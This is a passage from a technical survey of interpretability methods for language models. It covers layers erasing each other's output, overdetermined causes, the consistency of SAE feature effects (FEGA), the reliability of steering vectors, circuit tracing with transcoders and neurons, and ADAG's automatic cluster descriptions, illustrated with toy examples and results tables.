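Erasure seems to be common among the neurons that repair the most. In the models tested, most of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. In one Llama-7B example, the most active repairer among the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons repaired the most also changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens. A description such as "cancels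 this head" would therefore be wrong for most of these neurons most of the time.

Layers also partly erase each other's output when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer (attention and MLP together) adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2, but layers further apart did not. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network and was missing from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

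A negative cosine alone does not show that the second layer responds to the first. Patrawala and colleagues tested this by scaling one layer's contribution before the next layer read it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more. Removing it often made the next layer write in the same direction as the removed contribution, which resembles the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues saw.

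They then used the next layer's Jacobian, J, to find which parts of the contribution that layer cancels. In the notation of Query Lens, a small change v in the stream becomes v + Jv after the layer. If the layer's response along v is λv, the part along v becomes (1 + λ)v, so λ = −1 cancels it completely and λ = 0.5 makes it 1.5 times as large. They looked at the 50 directions with the largest shares of a layer's contribution, which together accounted for just over 15% of its variance. For these directions, λ clustered around −1 and 0.5 when the two layers opposed each other, and around 0 when they did not. The next layer therefore seems to remove some directions and strengthen others.

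Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", the candidates might be "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a feature for "thousand" could be active and have a clear direct effect at a position where the next layer cancels it. A description such as "suggests 'thousand', which the next layer removes if the context rules it out" would then be more accurate than a list of tokens.

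A feature can still affect the output after a later layer cancels it. λ measures only the part of the response along the feature's own direction, but the feature may also have changed the next layer's output in other directions. "Does little" is accurate only if those other responses are also small. None of these experiments removed individual SAE features, so it is uncertain how often later layers erase or replace them.

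### When either of two causes is enough

A backup begins to act only after the first component is removed. Two components can also act at the same time when either would be enough, which philosophers call overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing one rock at a time would therefore suggest that neither mattered.

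Removing a feature can have no effect when a later neuron's output is capped. Suppose two features each write 1, and the later neuron outputs their sum, capped at 1. With both features on, its output is 1. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Activation times gradient also gives zero for each feature, because the gradient is zero when the sum is above the cap.

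Each feature is better described as "turns on the later neuron, as does the other feature" than as "does little", which would be wrong. Mueller recommends also testing a component by switching it on in a text where it is off. In the example, turning on either feature while both are off raises the later neuron from 0 to 1. He also recommends varied prompts. A feature for geography and a feature for politics might both raise the logits of country names in one set of questions, but other questions would activate only one of them.

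Removing components in groups also works, but there are too many groups to try them all. An SAE with 32,000 features has about 512 million pairs, before counting groups of three or more. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a group by adding one component at a time. If removing a feature, alone or together with its likely substitutes, changes nothing, and switching it on changes nothing either, it is reasonable to say that the feature does little on the kinds of text tested.

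It is unclear how often ablation misses features for this reason. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown a clear case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up, so removing each one reveals its share. The MLP layers of GPT-2 Small that mattered little individually but a great deal together could be a case of overdetermination, or of many small contributions adding up. Mueller still considers it unacceptable to miss a few causes, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and ablation would then miss the same kinds every time.

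### Chains that do not reach the output

A feature can also have no effect on the output even though it affects a later feature that does. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but the boulder did not cause him to survive, because he would also have lived if it had never moved.

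Suppose feature A turns on feature B, which adds 2 to a token's logit, and feature D, which subtracts 2. Removing B alone lowers the logit by 2, but removing A turns off both B and D, so the logit doesn't change. An accurate description of A would be "turns on B and D, which cancel out for this token". "Promotes this token through B" would be false, even though A turns on B and B raises the logit.

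If A affects B and B affects the output, then under some conditions A also affects the output. One set of conditions is that every path from A to the output passes through B, and that A alone can bring B to any value B can take. Mueller thinks single neurons and features will rarely meet these conditions, because many components influence B and many paths go around it. The whole residual stream at one layer is a bottleneck of this kind, but it is too large to describe as one thing.

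Mueller shows that a search based only on output effects can miss the earlier features that activate a component. His example is a circuit that other researchers had found in Pythia-70M, which continues numbered lists, for instance by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The circuit contained a layer-3 feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained what activated this feature. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature's activation instead of on the output. He found layer-0 features for particular numbers, which fed layer-1 features for sequences of numbers. These fed layer-2 features for increasing sequences.

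Saying that one of the layer-0 features "helps the model recognise a numbered list" is more informative than saying it "has little effect on the output", though the second description may also be accurate. An explanation that included every such link would be too long to use. The same search also found features for numbers inside citations, perhaps only because the texts contained many citations.

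## Features that do different things in different contexts

A feature can have a large effect in every text where it is active and still be hard to describe, because the tokens it raises and lowers change from text to text. Methods that produce one token list per feature average these effects. Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), which keeps the effects separate and measures how consistent they are.

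### How one vector produces different effects

Removing an SAE feature always subtracts the same vector from the residual stream, scaled by the feature's activation. The effect on the output varies because later neurons, attention heads and rescaling steps also respond to the rest of the text.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, writes the effect of a small push along v as

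change in logits ≈ α J(h) v

where α is the size of the push, h is the stream vector and J(h) is the Jacobian of the later layers at h. The vector v is fixed, but J(h) changes with the text, and an averaged Jacobian hides this variation.

### From one feature to a cloud of effects

For each text in which a feature is active, FEGA replaces the stream vector at one position with the SAE's reconstruction of it and runs the later layers. It then does the same with a reconstruction that leaves the feature out. The effect is the difference between the two results:

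Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

A positive entry in Δ means that removing the feature raised that token's logit, so the feature had been suppressing the token. Both runs use an SAE reconstruction because if one used the original vector, Δ would also include the effect of the reconstruction error.

Repeating this for up to 64 texts gives a cloud of effects, each with one number for every token in the vocabulary. FEGA divides each effect by its length, which leaves only its direction, and reports variation in size separately. If the directions are d₁ to dₙ, the ray concentration is

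C = the average of dᵢ · dⱼ over all pairs of different texts

C = (|d₁ + ⋯ + dₙ|² − n) / (n(n − 1))

The two formulas give the same number, but the second avoids comparing every pair. C is 1 if all the effects point the same way, about 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they mostly oppose each other.

For example, the bracket feature from the toy model raises token A by 2 in code and token B by 2 in prose. If a text mixes code and prose so that both later neurons are active, the feature raises both tokens by 2.

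| Text | Effect of removal on (A, B) | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Code | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Prose | (0, −2) | (0, −1) |
| Mixed | (−2, −2) | (−0.71, −0.71) |

The cosine between code and prose is 0, and the cosine of either with the mixed text is 0.71, so C = (0 + 0.71 + 0.71) / 3 = 0.47. The second formula gives the same value. The directions add up to (−1.71, −1.71), which has a squared length of 5.83, and (5.83 − 3) / 6 = 0.47.

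Removing the feature has no effect in a text that is neither code nor prose. FEGA excludes such texts because an effect of zero has no direction. If it excludes more than 30% of a feature's texts for this reason, it does not assign the feature a shape.

### The shapes a cloud can have

A low C does not mean that the effects are disorganised. If a feature raised A by 2 in two texts and lowered it by 2 in a third, C would be −0.33, even though all three effects lie on one line. FEGA therefore checks for several shapes in a fixed order and keeps the first that fits:

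- One direction. C is at least 0.80, which corresponds to an angle of about 37° between two effects.
- Two-sided axis. A single line accounts for at least 80% of the directions' total squared length, and at least 15% of the texts fall on each side.
- Several modes. The effects form two to four groups, each with its own C of at least 0.70, and similar groups appear when FEGA refits them on subsets of the texts.
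- Low-dimensional span. Two, three, four or eight directions together account for at least 90% of the total.
- Structured variation around an average. After FEGA subtracts the average direction, two to four directions account for at least 80% of what remains.

The bracket feature's effects take only three directions, one for each kind of text, so with enough texts they would count as several modes. They also lie in a two-dimensional span, but FEGA checks for modes first. Hoang and colleagues call a cloud diffuse if it spreads over many directions without any of these shapes, and undefined if it also fails the test for diffuse effects. A feature with fewer than eight usable texts gets no label. The cutoffs are conventions, and other values would change the counts.

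### Value-like and pointer-like features

In programming, a value is a piece of stored information and a pointer stores the location of a value. Hoang and colleagues use these terms for two roles a feature can have. A value-like feature represents fixed information, such as the country France, while a pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying a word, on whatever the text supplies.

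Hoang and colleagues looked for value-like features with prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of". The search finds features that change the model's answer to "Japan" when their activations are replaced with those from a prompt about Tokyo, but don't change its answers about the language and continent of Paris. They ran it on three kinds of SAE that differ in how they keep most features off. It selected 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, 2,828 from the TopK SAE and 3,654 from the Matryoshka SAE. Each SAE has about 65,500 features, so the search selected nearly a fifth of those in the ReLU SAE. It seems unlikely that so many features represent countries, and this group probably includes many with other roles.

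The pointer-like features came from four tasks. In Literal Sequence Copying, the prompt is a string of random words in which one pattern occurs twice. If "enlarged" followed the pattern the first time, the model should produce "enlarged" the second time. In Word Content, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of trigger words, and the model has to find one of the sets among distractors and give its label. In PrOntoQA, the model has to apply rules about invented words. In Token Translation, it has to translate single words, so it also draws on stored knowledge.

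For each task, Hoang and colleagues used 1,000 families of 50 similar prompts, all of which the model answered correctly. They kept a feature if it was active at the last token in at least 90% of all prompts and if, in at least 90% of families, it was active there in at least 90% of the family's prompts. This left between 4 and 78 features for each task and SAE, none of which the city-country search had selected. Some features recurred across tasks. For example, four of the five TopK features for copying were also among the nine for Word Content.

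To check that these features matter, the researchers removed each set at the last position and measured accuracy. Accuracy started at 100% because they used only prompts the model had answered correctly. For comparison, they also removed 20 random sets of the same size, whose features had similar activation frequencies and strengths. The next table gives the results for the TopK SAE.

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy (%) | Average accuracy with random sets (%) |
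|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Word Content | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| PrOntoQA | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Token Translation | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

Across the three SAEs, accuracy dropped by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, always more than the average drop for the random sets. This shows that the selected sets contribute to the tasks, but the researchers did not measure accuracy after removing features one at a time, so some features in the sets may contribute little.

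### How often each shape occurs

The next table shows the percentage of features with each label. The pointer-like column combines all tasks and SAEs, and a feature counts once for each task it was selected for. The low-dimensional row includes both structured variation around an average and a few clouds that lie roughly along one line but fail the stricter tests.

| Label | Pointer-like | City-country, ReLU | City-country, TopK | City-country, Matryoshka |
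|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 66.5 | 61.7 | 37.8 | 43.4 |
| Diffuse | 31.0 | 24.1 | 23.7 | 25.8 |
| Low-dimensional | 1.3 | 14.0 | 36.3 | 30.3 |
| One direction | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Two-sided axis or several modes | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Number of features | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Very few features in any group have effects that point in one direction. A single ranking of tokens would fit the effects of at most about one feature in a hundred.

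Hoang and colleagues describe the effects of pointer-like features as predominantly diffuse. This holds for 74 of the 80 pointer-like features whose clouds FEGA could classify, but it could not classify the other 159. They also conclude that value-like features more often have low-dimensional effects. For example, removing a feature for France could make the names of other countries more likely in one sentence and the names of languages more likely in another, so its effects would lie along a few shared directions instead of one.

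The number of texts may explain part of this difference. A feature with eight usable texts passes the test for an eight-dimensional span even if its effects point in eight unrelated directions, because those eight directions account for everything. If it had 64 texts with unrelated effects, eight directions would account for only an eighth of the total. Pointer-like features are active in almost every prompt of their task, so they easily reach the limit of 64 texts. City-country features are often much rarer, and between 40% and 59% of those selected from each SAE had too few usable texts for a label. Hoang and colleagues treat most labels from fewer than 32 texts as exploratory.

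### How far the result goes

The way pointer-like features were selected almost guarantees that their effects will vary. They had to be active whatever the correct answer was, so any that help produce the answer must raise different tokens in different prompts.

FEGA also gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight. Gemma-2-2B has about 256,000 tokens. Suppose removing a feature always lowers the same token's logit by 2, and also shifts every other token's logit by 0.01, up or down in a pattern that differs between texts. The squares of the small shifts add up to 256,000 × 0.01² = 25.6, compared with 4 for the main effect. C would then be about 4 / 29.6 = 0.14, even though the effect that matters most for the prediction is the same every time.

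Hoang and colleagues removed features only at the position where the model makes its prediction, so the results do not cover features that act by marking earlier words for attention heads to find. All the features come from the output of layer 12 in one 26-layer model. Other layers could give different results, because features closer to the output pass through fewer layers that could vary their effects.

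Duan measured something similar in four models by adding a feature's vector to the stream at the end of short Wikipedia passages, including some where the feature was inactive. The measure is the average cosine, ignoring the sign, between the effect in each passage and the feature's average effect. The next table gives the range of averages for groups of 25 to 32 features and the number of layers after the feature.

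| Model | Later layers | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80–0.88 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.21–0.22 |

A cosine of 0.2 means only about 4% of an effect's squared length lies along the average effect. Effects are much less consistent in the two models with many later layers, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that effects vary more in earlier layers of Gemma-3-1B. However, the four models also differ in size and kind of SAE, so the number of later layers may not be the only cause.

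Duan also tried to predict which features would have consistent effects without steering them, using properties such as how close a feature's vector is to those of other features. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, the features Duan expected to be consistent were more consistent than those expected to vary, but there was no significant difference in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the larger models, researchers may therefore have to measure a feature's effects in many texts before they know whether one description is enough.

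### Steering that works in reverse

Researchers had already seen varying effects from steering vectors, which do not come from an SAE. To make a steering vector, they average the activations on answers that show some behaviour and subtract the average on answers that do not. They then add the vector to the residual stream to encourage the behaviour.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured how steering changed the gap between the logits of the desired and undesired answers. In several sets, the vector shifted the logits toward the undesired answer for almost half of the questions. The effect often depended on whether the desired answer was option A or B, or "Yes" or "No", even though the data used to make the vectors had equal numbers of each.

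Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found reversals in Llama-2-7B Chat for about a third of questions across 36 of these sets. The share per set ranged from 3% to 50%, and at 50% the vector is as likely to discourage the behaviour as to encourage it. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences used in the average pointed in similar directions.

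These reversals are compatible with FEGA, which found two-sided axes for only 14 of more than 10,000 city-country features. The steering studies measure the gap between two tokens, which can only grow or shrink, so an effect could reverse on those tokens and still be diffuse over the whole vocabulary. The reversals also partly reflect how researchers build the vectors, so they are only indirect evidence about SAE features.

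In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) argues that adding one constant vector is too simple a way to steer many behaviours. *IDEEA* (2026) proposes a method that keeps several directions for one concept and chooses between them based on the model's current activations. Describing such a concept's effect would also require saying which direction applies when.

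### Descriptions with a condition

A description can allow for context by giving a feature's role instead of naming a token. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied unusually active SAE features in Gemma-2-2B that come in pairs with nearly opposite vectors. Some pairs in the middle layers seem to track the current topic. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

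Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one member of each pair and asked a judge model which member's activating passages the new text resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge rated the match unclear in 2 to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same context, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other contexts. A description like "pushes the text towards the topic that activated this feature earlier" fits these results. Sun and colleagues note that each feature might instead have a fixed meaning too abstract to recognise.

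A feature that supports copying can affect different tokens in each prompt but always affect the token with the same role. Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit of the token to be copied by 2 and does nothing else. In three prompts where that token is "enlarged", "apple" and "car", the effects are at right angles, so C = 0, as it would be for unrelated effects. But the change in the logit of "the token that followed the earlier match" is −2 in every prompt. The description "supports copying the token that followed the earlier match" would therefore be exactly right, although no list of tokens would describe the feature.

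A description like this needs more data than a token list. The explainer has to see each prompt next to the logit changes it produced, which a profile built for each prompt would preserve. The prompts also have to separate competing descriptions:

- Changing only the word after the first match should move the effect to the new word.
- Removing the first match should remove the effect. If the feature still makes the most likely token more likely, it may simply raise the model's confidence.
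- Other words in the prompt should be unaffected. If they also become less likely when the feature is removed, "supports repeating words from the prompt" would be a better description.

In experiments by Hoang and colleagues, removing the five TopK copying features together made the model fail on about a third of the prompts, whose answers varied widely. But this is the effect of removing the whole set, and any single feature in it might do something narrower. The overlap with Word Content suggests that "copying" may be too narrow a description of four of the five features, because the Word Content task requires the model to look up a label.

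In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show how to test a conditional description. They fine-tuned a model to read a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the model's activations but not in the written text. If the model uses the changed bit, it should apply the next move to that bit.

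The next bit matched this prediction in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% when the researchers edited random directions instead. They then kept the original edit and changed the next move. The model gave the answer for the new move 57 and 68 percentage points more often than the answer for the old one. The description "changes the bit that the next move acts on" predicts most of the edit's effects, even though the edit has no fixed effect on the output. This test was possible because the researchers knew the rule for updating the state. For a feature in ordinary text, they would first have to guess the rule.

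The effect of steering also depends on the size of the change. In two other models, Shih and colleagues used steering vectors 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference in activations between prompts that demonstrate a task correctly and prompts that do not. These vectors improved performance on the task but had little effect when scaled to the size of the natural difference. A conditional description that passes tests only under strong steering may therefore not apply to the feature's normal activity.

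## Describing features by the circuits they feed

To describe a feature as one that "closes an open bracket in the style of the surrounding text", a person has to know which later components respond to it and what other inputs those components depend on. Logit changes alone don't show this. Circuit tracing tries to find these components and inputs by following a prediction backwards through the network. For a single prompt, it produces an attribution graph whose nodes are input tokens, features and output logits. Each edge has a weight that estimates how much one node contributed to another.

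### A linear copy of the model for one prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds its graphs from a cross-layer transcoder. Like an ordinary transcoder, it is a dictionary of features that reproduces the outputs of MLP layers, but each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. When the researchers replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts.

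Replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders gives a copy that is too rough to explain the original, so a closer copy is made for each prompt. This copy keeps the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed at their values from the original run, and adds back the error, which is the part of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. On that prompt, its activations and logits exactly match the original model's.

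In the copy, everything between two features is linear, so the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is a simple product:

edge(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

Here aₛ is the activation of s, and w is the rate at which the input to t changes with aₛ. This rate includes every path from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, except those that pass through another feature. The edges into t sum to its total input before thresholding.

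In the toy model, the graph for a piece of code has two edges of 1 into neuron 1, one from the bracket feature and one from the component that represents code. The threshold subtracts 1.5, and the remaining 0.5 produces an edge of 2 to token A. The graph for prose has neuron 2 and token B instead, and the two graphs together show the whole circuit.

Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. All three fed the same later features, which promoted a D in the right position of an acronym and in turn fed features that promoted "DAG". On this prompt, the useful description of all three is "this word starts with D".

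### Tracing neurons instead of features

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for one on Gemma 2 9B. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this training in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by tracing the model's own neurons, which also leaves no reconstruction error to add back.

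They still need a linear copy of the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which is the output of the function z · σ(z), where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1. The copy fixes σ(z) at its value on the prompt, so the function multiplies z by a constant. This constant is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point on the function's curve, which can differ from the curve's slope at that point.

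The product needs one more rule. If the two numbers are 2 and 3, the neuron's activation is 6, but number times gradient gives 6 for each of them and 12 in total. The researchers halve both, and the attributions at every layer then add up to the output. The attribution of neuron v on a prompt is

attribution(v) = v · ∂m/∂v

where m is the quantity to explain and the derivative runs through the linear copy. It includes routes through other neurons. For the edges, Arora and colleagues also block the gradient at the MLP layers in between, so that each edge carries only the part of an effect that no other neuron has processed.

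The method was tested on prompts like "The parents", where the model has to prefer "are" to "is". Faithfulness is the share of the logit gap between the two verbs that remains when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average value. About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, removing nine-tenths of the candidate edges still kept faithfulness over 80%. Edges that included the routes through other neurons did worse.

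They then traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 neurons with large attributions. From these they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". One of the "say a capital" neurons already had an automatic description, based on the texts that activate it, as a neuron for the word "is" when the text refers to state capitals. Changing this neuron's activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions. Its position in the graph suggests that it helps the model answer with a capital instead of a state, which is missing from the activation-based description.

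### Pruning, errors and long distances

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers keep only the most influential part. Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge with its absolute value and divide the edges into each node by their sum, which turns them into shares. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another over all routes is

B = A + A² + A³ + ⋯ = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

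Suppose a "Digital" feature supplies 0.6 of the input to a feature for the letter D, the D feature supplies 0.5 of the input to a "DAG" feature, and the "DAG" feature supplies 0.4 of the input to the logit. This route has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. The default settings keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the logits, which usually removes about nine nodes in ten.

Pruning the graph removes features with weak effects first. Because the pruning calculation uses absolute values, it can also keep a feature whose effects on the output cancel, such as one that equally activates a feature promoting an output and another suppressing it. This feature looks influential in the graph, but ablating it does not change the output.

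Error nodes also limit the graphs because they contribute to other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a trace stops when it reaches one. On one prompt with deliberately misspelled words, almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the features that made the model refuse the request.

Even without large errors, the copy may react to a change differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two by perturbing features in both. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Early features must be traced through many layers to reach the output, so the graph is least reliable for them, although this is where it is most needed.

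In the graphs, a node's influence over all routes still predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge to the logits did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of ablation was 0.72. These comparisons cover only effects that pass through fixed attention, so they leave out features that act by changing where a head attends.

### Edges for one prompt and weights for all prompts

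An edge is specific to one prompt, but part of it is the same for every prompt. If two features interact only through the residual stream, the connection between them is a fixed number, V, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. It is the dot product of the vector the first feature writes and the direction the second one reads. A list of a feature's largest virtual weights might seem to describe what the feature does across all texts.

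The list is misleading. Millions of features share a stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair of features has some weight between them. Many large weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect. The researchers call this interference. One feature in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games, yet many of its strongest connections by virtual weight are to features with no clear relation to games.

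To filter out interference, they multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the source s is active when the target t is active:

V · E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

where E is the average over a large collection of text. Suppose both features are either off or at an activation of 1. A weight of 5 between features that coincide in one in a thousand of the target's activations becomes 0.005. A weight of 0.1 from a source that is active whenever the target is stays at 0.1. With this correction, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense.

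The correction also hides some real connections. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight is zero even if the suppression is important. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and things suppress features that represent being unable to answer. The average also favours pairs that are often active together over pairs with a strong connection, and it leaves out everything that attention heads carry between positions.

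For the bracket feature in the toy model, corrected weights would show connections of weight 1 to neurons 1 and 2. That would support the description "feeds two components that close brackets", but the single-prompt graphs are still needed to tell which neuron responds in code and which in prose.

Virtual weights worked best on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most connections between these features were easy to interpret. For example, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 fed features for sums ending in 5. When the researchers had looked only at ordinary texts, they had mistaken a feature of this kind for one that represents any sum ending in 5, which would also respond to 7 + 8. They were misled by what tended to come right after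 the places where the feature was active.

### Attribution profiles

Reading a graph takes a long time, and most of that time goes into working out what each node does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate this step. ADAG (short for "automatically describing attribution graphs") starts from the neuron circuits of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gives each neuron an attribution profile for each prompt. The profile has two parts:

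input attribution to token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution to token j = a · ∂yⱼ/∂a

In the first formula, xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token in the prompt, and a is the neuron's activation. In the second, yⱼ is the logit of one of the five most likely next tokens. Both derivatives are computed through the linear copy, so they include the neuron's indirect effects as far as the copy captures them.

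For the bracket feature, the profile would be 4 for token A and 0 for token B in code, and the reverse in prose. These gradient estimates are twice the ablation values, but they distinguish the two contexts. An explainer given both prompts and their profiles might describe how the feature's effect depends on context.

A profile can also cover tokens far from the position where the neuron is active. Arora and colleagues argue that the usual evidence has a "locality bias" because it concentrates on that position. To test how much this matters, they took 128 random neurons from each layer and found the 20 passages that activated each one most. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for the activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, an increasing share of the attribution went to tokens further back.

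They tested outputs on 100 web documents by finding, for each prediction, the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the actual next token. In layer 0, this neuron was on an earlier token more than half the time. That would happen about 96% of the time if all positions in these 128-token texts were equally likely, so even layer 0 strongly favours the current position. Still, methods that follow a feature only at its own position, such as Query Lens, would miss the largest layer-0 contribution in most cases.

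Both tests exclude the start-of-text marker. In later layers, most of the input attribution goes to this marker, probably because attention heads attend to it by default. The profiles for later neurons therefore cover only a small part of the total attribution.

### Grouping neurons with similar profiles

A circuit of several hundred neurons is too large to read one description at a time, so ADAG sorts the neurons into clusters. For two neurons on one prompt, it computes the cosine similarity p of their input attributions and the cosine similarity q of their output contributions. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two with the harmonic mean:

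similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

The harmonic mean is high only if both values are high. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, it is 0.32, while the ordinary average is 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions, with p = 0.9 and q = −0.6, their similarity is zero. ADAG averages the similarity over all prompts in which both neurons belong to the circuit. The researchers then choose the number of clusters, and a standard algorithm divides the neurons among them.

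Keeping neurons with opposite effects in separate clusters is important for output descriptions, because averaging a neuron that promotes "Austin" with one that suppresses it would leave no effect to describe. With 64 clusters, almost none of the pairs that ADAG grouped together had fully opposite contributions, compared with 10.3% of the pairs grouped by a common method, k-means on the joined profiles.

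The clusters are not sharply separated, however. Their silhouette score was only 0.19, where a score near 0 means the clusters overlap and a score of 1 means they are tight and far apart. Some neurons could probably have been placed in a neighbouring cluster and received a different description.

### Writing and scoring the descriptions

ADAG averages the profiles within a cluster and generates separate descriptions for inputs and outputs. For inputs, an explainer model receives the prompts with the most important words marked. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives each prompt, the five candidate tokens and the cluster's contribution to each token, scaled to a whole number from −10 to 10.

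ADAG tests each description by giving it to a second model, the simulator, along with the prompts and candidate tokens but not the real contributions. The simulator estimates each contribution, and the description's score is the correlation between the estimated and real contributions over all prompts. ADAG writes several descriptions for each cluster and keeps the one with the highest score.

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with those of an expert annotator who saw the same evidence. They used eight sets of neurons that researchers had grouped by hand for the Dallas question. The next table gives the scores for output contributions.

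| Group | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| Texas | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Capital | 0.792 | 0.828 |
| Location | 0.579 | 0.739 |
| Say Austin | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Say a capital | 0.518 | 0.727 |
| Say a location | 0.656 | 0.846 |
| State | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Mean | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The human and the model scored about the same on inputs, at 0.779 and 0.774. The model's advantage on outputs comes partly from the procedure. Its score is the best of 20 attempts, chosen with the same simulator and prompts as the final comparison. In a separate test on input descriptions, going from five attempts to 20 raised the scores substantially. Another possible reason is that a person writes for human readers, while the language model's wording suits another language model better.

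A high score means that the description predicts the attributions, which are estimates from the linear copy. Confirming that the cluster affects the output in this way requires an ablation.

### Ablating the Dallas clusters

Llama normally answers "Austin" to the Dallas question, with a probability of 96.5%. Arora and colleagues set each cluster to zero in turn. The next table shows the three cases they highlight.

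| Cluster removed | Most likely answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5 |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4, Oklahoma 3.2 |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7, Oklahoma 22.1, Atlanta 11.8 |
| "Not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4 |

All three changes fit the labels. Removing the first cluster makes the model output states instead of capitals, and removing the second removes information about which state is in question. The third suppresses southern capitals, so removing it makes "Austin" slightly more likely. Removing any of the other 22 listed clusters left the probability of "Austin" between 87.9% and 96.9%. For most of these, the ablation is weak evidence about whether the label is right, because the probability hardly changed.

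The researchers also removed the same clusters on questions with other answers, which is a harder test. On the question whose answer is Atlanta, removing the cluster labeled "state name bias" cut the probability of the wrong answer "Georgia" to 34.0%, from about 63% with inactive or irrelevant clusters removed. The Dallas question showed a similar, smaller drop for "Texas". But on the question whose answer is Sacramento, removing the cluster raised "California" from about 1% to 1.7% and cut "Sacramento" from about 94% to 74.2%. There the cluster mainly supported the correct capital, a role its label doesn't suggest.

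ADAG's short labels, which a third model writes by summarising the input and output descriptions, also lose information. One cluster is labelled "Iowa geography" although, according to its output description, it suppresses the names of states and capitals. Another cluster appears under two labels of different scope, "not[factual city answers]", which covers any city, and "not[Phoenix Arizona]", which covers a single state.

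Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a case in which Llama sometimes gives harmful medical advice, and found clusters whose attributions correlated with how often it gave such advice.

### The range of a cluster's description

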